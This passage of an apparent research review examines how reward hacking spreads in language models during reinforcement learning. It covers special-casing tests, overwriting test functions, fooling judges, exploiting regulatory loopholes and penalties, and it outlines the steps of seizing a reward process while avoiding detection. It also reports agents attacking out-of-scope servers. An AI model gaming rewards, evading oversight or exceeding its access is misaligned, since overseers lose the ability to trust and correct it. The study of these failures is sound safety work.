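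The researchers also report that training on their hack-free examples raised hacking nearly as much as ordinary training on only hacks. A reader reasonably called this comparison misleading, because the ordinary training kept the instruction to special-case in its prompts. That made it in effect inoculation prompting, which should reduce the spread of hacking.

The experiment therefore supports the closeness argument less strongly than its title suggests. Written reasoning is part of a model's output, so the training did reinforce a behavior, namely writing about how to pass the tests. The experiment does show that training can make an exploit more common even if the scorer never rewards it. The researchers think this mechanism is almost certainly not why commercial models reward hack today.

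### Rival explanations

Several accounts other than conceptual closeness could explain these results, and they make different predictions.

| What spreads | Prediction |
|---|---|
| An idea shared by particular exploits | Exploits close to the trained one increase more than other misconduct |
| A view of what kind of assistant the model is | Descriptions of the assistant are enough, and many kinds of misconduct increase together |
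| A habit of following instructions | Hacking increases when the prompt asks for it and stops when the prompt forbids it |
| Leaked examples | Only the leaked exploits increase, and removing the examples removes the effect |

Although leaked examples of hacking are the easiest possible cause to test for, they explain the least. The Anthropic documents contained no demonstrations of hacking, yet they also made Haiku more deceptive and more likely to tell users what matched their politics, changes that a few overlooked examples could not have caused.

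Instruction following explains much of the effect of supervised inoculation, where an irrelevant request gives little protection. It does not explain the behavior of Zhao and colleagues' model, which hacked in 53.6% of answers when instructed not to. It also cannot explain why hacking increased after training on hack-free answers, since Azarbal and colleagues had removed the instruction before training.

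A change in how the model represents the assistant fits the document experiments best. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in 6.9-billion-parameter models trained from scratch. The models chose between a good and a bad action for an AI in a described situation. Adding documents about badly behaved AIs, about 1% of the training text, raised the share of bad choices from 45% to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved ones lowered it to 9%. On questions that no document had covered, the negative documents had no effect, while the positive ones still cut bad choices from 40% to 6%. So descriptions can change how a model predicts an assistant will act, though it seems harder to worsen the predicted behavior this way than to improve it.

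Even this might be closer to imitation than to a change in the model's goals. A model that has read that Claude always reward hacks can imitate that behavior without caring about reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) avoids this problem by using documents that describe what graders reward but not how any model behaves. If a model then changes its answers to match what graders reward, it cannot be copying a character described in the documents.

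A shared idea and a changed character are the hardest explanations to tell apart, since both predict that rewarding one exploit will encourage others. A changed character should encourage them more evenly, but the increase was uneven in Yudelson and Ivanov's reinforcement learning experiments. Tan and colleagues' inoculated model also kept writing insecure code without becoming malicious. Both results favor an explanation narrower than character, but neither shows that it is a shared idea, because exploits in similar tasks also share code, prompts and the skills they require.

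## Which exploits stay out of reach

The fourth premise of the closeness argument is that transfer can make a rare exploit frequent enough for direct reward to take over, though a few appearances may not be enough. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, a small Qwen model learned to fool judges with answers such as a lone "{". Each exploit that took hold had first earned reward between 234 and 804 times. An exploit counted as having taken hold when the share of answers that were wrong, of that type, and accepted by the judge had risen by at least five percentage points.

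The researchers predict which exploit will win from its exposure, the expected number of rewarded uses per training step:

exposure = N · p · a

Here N is the number of rollouts per step, p is the exploit's behavioral probability and a is the share of its uses that the judge accepts. In the main runs, no exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold. With 256 rollouts per step, that is about 0.75% of rollouts.

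The original model was far below this level. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled responses contained any of the 14 types of exploit, so its exposure would have been under 0.03 even with a judge that accepted them all. In three control runs without seeded examples, no exploit took hold within 300 steps. Those runs rewarded no neighboring exploit, so they don't test transfer, but they show that transfer would have to raise the rate about 70-fold. The largest gain among the held-out results compared earlier was 27-fold.

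The threshold depends on the training setup. Overwriting `run_tests()` took over from a starting rate of only about 0.23 attempts per step.

### Having the idea but not the skill

Suppose an exploit takes 20 steps and the model succeeds at each one 70% of the time. If the steps are independent and one failure ruins the attempt, each attempt has a 0.7²⁰ ≈ 0.0008 chance of success, no matter how likely the model is to try the exploit. If the model tries it in one rollout out of a thousand, a million rollouts would contain about 0.8 successes on average.

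Models sometimes find an exploit without being able to use it. In the text-based games built by Roth and colleagues, opening a file that contained the solution reliably raised the win rate. Exploiting a logical bug helped only in some games, and some models seemed unable to work out how to turn a bug into a win.

*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) assumes that reinforcement learning cannot adequately solve problems beyond those the model can already reach by trial and error.

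However, ordinary training also improves skill, and small improvements at each step compound. If the success rate per step rises from 70% to 90%, the 20-step plan succeeds 12% of the time, about 150 times as often. None of that training has to involve exploits, because honest coding tasks also reward editing files, reading scripts and recovering from errors. If the model can also detect a failed step and retry it once, the 70% rate becomes 91% and the plan succeeds 15% of the time. Some exploits can't be retried, though, because a failed attempt may break the tests or end the run.

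Gains in skill and willingness also multiply. If transfer made attempts 20 times as common and ordinary training made each attempt 150 times as likely to succeed, the expected number of successes in the million rollouts would rise from 0.8 to about 2,400.

Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning builds this kind of skill. *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents* (2026) trained a model to gain administrator rights on simulated Linux systems, a task that takes several rounds of commands. After supervised fine-tuning, the model succeeded within 20 rounds in 76% of runs. Reinforcement learning raised this to 88–90%, depending on the reward.

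Those figures come from the best checkpoint under each reward. With more training, success on new systems fell while success on the training systems stayed high, so part of the skill was specific to the training scenarios. The model was also competent at the start, so the result is only weak evidence about whether training can build a skill that a model almost entirely lacks.

### Rediscovering loopholes in social rules

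An exploit may also match no idea the model already has. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, came close to testing this by training Qwen3-30B-A3B to write strategies under simulated regulations. Their main set contains 32 real regulations, on subjects from airline tickets to bankruptcy, without the amendments that later closed known loopholes. The prompt included the rules and the scoring system, but no instruction to look for loopholes. A second model turned each strategy into actions and scored the simulated outcome. Whenever a strategy exploited a loophole, the software added a rule against it to the prompt, so the next strategy had to work differently.

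The researchers compared reinforcement learning with three methods that used the same number of rollouts but no training. They also ran tests on 20 invented regulations with planted loopholes, and on versions of those regulations set in fictional worlds. The table gives the percentage of known loopholes that each method found.

| Method | Real regulations | Invented regulations | Fictional worlds |
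|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling the untrained model | 54 | 44 | 61 |
| Prompting it repeatedly with the added rules | 43 | 46 | 51 |
| Evolutionary search | 53 | 52 | 59 |
| Reinforcement learning | 61 | 52 | 52 |

Reinforcement learning did best on the real regulations, but sampling the model without that training found nearly nine tenths as many loopholes, so most were already within reach. Many were probably in the model's pretraining text, since the researchers had collected them from news reports, forums and policy documents. One strategy for cheap flights matched nine of the ten real amendments and used an established name for one of the tricks, "hidden city" ticketing.

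On drug patents, the trained model first found the loophole that a 2003 US law had closed, then the one that a 2013 court ruling had restricted, and then others that Congress had only considered closing. Liu and colleagues treat this as an example of novelty, but recall would explain this order just as well, because people have had longer to write about the older loopholes and the proposed reforms were already public.

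The untrained model found 61% of the loopholes in the fictional worlds, where recalling a particular law could not help, so it did not need to have read about the specific rule. But the researchers built the planted loopholes from general types described in earlier literature, and the model may have known those types.

The study does contain evidence of transfer. A model trained only on the real regulations found more loopholes in each of the other two sets than a model trained directly on that set, by over 15 percentage points at its best checkpoint. Choosing the best checkpoint afterward inflates this result. In the fictional worlds, direct training had done worse than no training, so the gain over the untrained model could be as little as about six points.

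Limits on exploration made little difference in this study. On three of the real regulations, the trained model found 70% of the loopholes on average. Sampling less varied strategies never lowered this below 57%, and KL penalties with weights of up to 0.5 left it between 67% and 73%. With rewards between 0 and 2, a weight of 0.5 should let one strategy gain at most about 4 units of log-odds over another, which would raise a one-in-a-million strategy to only about 55 in a million. The loopholes were therefore probably not rare before training.

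### Exploits nobody had described

About 13% of the distinct strategies that reinforcement learning found for the real regulations matched no known amendment, compared with about 11% for repeated prompting and evolutionary search. Some of the unmatched strategies may be new loopholes, but others may not work, and Liu and colleagues caution that someone would have to check whether they are feasible.

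Agents without language pretraining provide clearer cases. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behavior by AI systems. In one, agents playing hide-and-seek in a physics simulator learned to stand on a box and "surf" across the floor, because the simulator let them propel themselves even when they weren't touching the ground. They also learned to remove ramps from the game by pushing them through a wall at a particular angle. In another account, agents playing StarCraft II learned to move their units out of the area where they had control, which handed the units to the game's fairly competent built-in AI.

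These agents could not have read about the flaws, so an agent can find an unfamiliar exploit. But the agents had a small set of simple movements, and almost any movement changes the simulated world a little. Random variation helps a language model much less when it must write several exact commands.

Trial and error also misses many exploits that are well within an agent's ability. *Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) used reinforcement learning to look for unfair ways to score in the ice hockey game NHL 26. In 20 ordinary training runs with different random seeds, every agent ended up with one of the same two shots. Once one shot scores reliably, ordinary training does little to encourage the agent to look for another. A method designed to look for different strategies found both shots and eight more.

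### Whether penalties spread

Closeness could also help the designers. A model that represents an exploit as a kind of cheating may also represent it as forbidden, and penalizing one exploit might then make others rarer. Documents about an honest Claude similarly lowered reward hacking without penalizing any particular exploit.

*Countdown-Code* tested penalties directly by reducing the reward for a puzzle solution that passed by cheating from 1 to 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Honest performance recovered and kept improving during training. The effect also appeared to carry over to ordinary programming problems, where hard-coding fell from 38% to 15% on one set and from 14% to 3% on another.

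However, these reductions are relative to a model that learned to cheat on the puzzles when trained without a penalty. The penalty may only have kept that habit from developing and spreading. On the first set, the 15% rate is still well above the 3% measured before training. An unpenalized exploit would have to fall below its starting rate to show that the penalty itself had generalized.

A penalty that leaves some reward for cheating discourages it only where honest work often succeeds, and can even reinforce it on hard problems. Suppose one rollout in sixteen cheats and earns 0.5. Its advantage is about +0.47 if the other fifteen fail and about −0.47 if they all solve the problem honestly.

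Beigi and colleagues compared how far hacking spreads with how far a prevention method that relies on a trained detector spreads. Training a model to be sycophantic raised its rate of gaming code from 4.2% to 28.3%, multiplying the odds by nine. Applying the prevention method to sycophancy lowered code gaming from 61.3% to 48.2%, multiplying the odds by 0.59. In log-odds, the first effect was about four times as large as the second, although the two kinds of training may not have been equally strong.

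Blocking an exploit seems to protect even less. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* repeated four runs with one type of answer always marked wrong, and another exploit took hold in every run. Two of these runs blocked the exploit that had originally taken over, which delayed the first takeover by only 10 and 20 steps. The Qwen coding model from *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* likewise switched to whichever exploit still worked. If marking one exploit wrong strongly discouraged cheating in general, the others should have become rarer.

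Training can also change whether a model treats a behavior as forbidden. Khursheed and colleagues trained GPT-OSS 20B to follow written rules, including one against causing harm, then rewarded it for answering harmful requests rewritten as math problems. After 60 steps it gave harmful answers to 60% of them, compared with 82% for a model trained without the rules. By step 120 the rates were about the same. A version trained without the rule against harm learned to give harmful answers about as slowly, so that rule does not explain the delay.

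By the end, the reasoning before 92% of the rule-trained models' harmful answers included an argument that their rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the model without the rules. An exploit could lose its connection to "forbidden" in the same way. The model would still have the rule but would no longer classify the exploit as a violation.

### Where transfer might stop

The same experiment shows that a behavior can stay within one format. Training rewarded harmful answers to the math versions of requests and penalized harmful answers to the plain versions. In the original GPT-OSS 20B, the rate of harmful answers on new math versions rose from 8% to 82%. The rate rose somewhat for requests rewritten as code, but barely for those presented as scenes in a story. The underlying requests were equally harmful, so a shared idea was not enough to spread the behavior evenly across formats.

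Safety training can also fail to carry over from one setting to another. In *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment*, thezvi quotes a finding by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic about models that had learned to reward hack in real coding environments. Standard safety training on chat-like prompts made these models behave well in chat-like tests, but their misalignment persisted in agentic tasks. More varied safety training worked better. A penalty that teaches a model to avoid an idea in conversation may therefore not stop it from using the same idea as an exploit in a coding environment.

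The presence of a grader could be another boundary. A model that has learned to do whatever its grader rewards might use many different exploits where it expects to be graded, and few elsewhere. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, measured how strongly models follow a grader's preferences. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on documents about fictional graders. In one copy's documents, the grader prefers some feature of code and another authority, such as the user or the developer, prefers its opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are reversed. The measure is

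grader gap = (rate of the feature when the grader prefers it) − (rate of the feature when the other authority prefers it)

If the feature appears in 80% of the first copy's programs and 30% of the second's, the gap is 50 points. A model that ignores both preferences would have a gap near zero.

The researchers applied this to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other pairs of authorities stayed small. The late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. In one test, completing the task required breaking a promise not to use a certain tool. In another, the model faced negative consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

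Training on exploits can strengthen this tendency. In a version of GPT-OSS 120B that Redwood Research trained to reward hack, the average grader gap for one coding feature was 86 points, compared with 33 in the original model. A similarly trained version of Kimi K2.5 changed much less.

Højmark and colleagues did not test whether exploits disappear when the model believes that nobody is grading it. Even if they do, that would not weaken the fourth premise, because every rollout in reinforcement learning has a grader. A model that seeks reward only when graded would still be fully exposed to new exploits during training, and only its later behavior would be limited. Explicitly prohibiting exploits doesn't reliably prevent them either, since the coding model trained by Zhao and colleagues hacked in more than half of its answers when told not to.

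### Sorting exploits by familiarity and skill

Whether limited exploration still protects against an exploit depends on how familiar the idea is and how much skill the exploit takes. The ratings below are rough and would change with the model and the environment.

| Exploit | Familiarity of the idea | Skill needed | Does limited exploration still protect? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special-casing visible tests | High | Low | No, ordinary sampling produces it |
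| Overwriting the test function | High | Low | Barely, since it can take over from about 0.1% of outputs |
| Odd strings that fool a judge | Moderate | Very low | Yes in short runs, unless other training makes them more common |
| Known types of loophole in written rules | High | Moderate | No, an untrained model finds many of them |
| Several exact commands that overwrite a score | High in general, low in detail | Moderate | Yes, until transfer or better skills make success more likely |
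| A bug that nobody has described | None | Varies | Usually, unless the model can search for it |
| A long plan to take over the reward process | High in general, low in detail | Very high | Yes for weaker models, less for strong agents |

The closeness argument adds little for special-casing, which training can already sample and reward. It matters most for the exact commands that overwrite a score, because a model that became moderately more willing and more skilled could start making complete attempts in its rollouts.

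Rewarding other exploits should barely help a model find an undescribed bug if it cannot read the grader's code. If it can, it needs only the habit of looking at the code, which is how DeepSeek-R1-Zero found the flaw in a checking script.

A long plan to take over the reward process might involve finding where the software computes scores, gaining access to that system, changing it and avoiding detection. The 20-step arithmetic applies fully here because an unfinished plan may earn nothing. The plan must also raise the score within the same rollout, because training does not reinforce steps that raise scores only in later rollouts.

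These obstacles offer less protection as agents become more capable. Khursheed and colleagues cite a case in which OpenAI agents attacked the servers of the AI company Hugging Face, even though they had noted in their reasoning that the attack was out of scope. They also cite a Claude model that kept attacking real targets after arguing that the targets were simulated. Agents that can carry out such attacks already have some of the skills needed to take over the reward process. Protection then depends more on how rarely they attempt a takeover, and transfer from smaller exploits could make those attempts more common.
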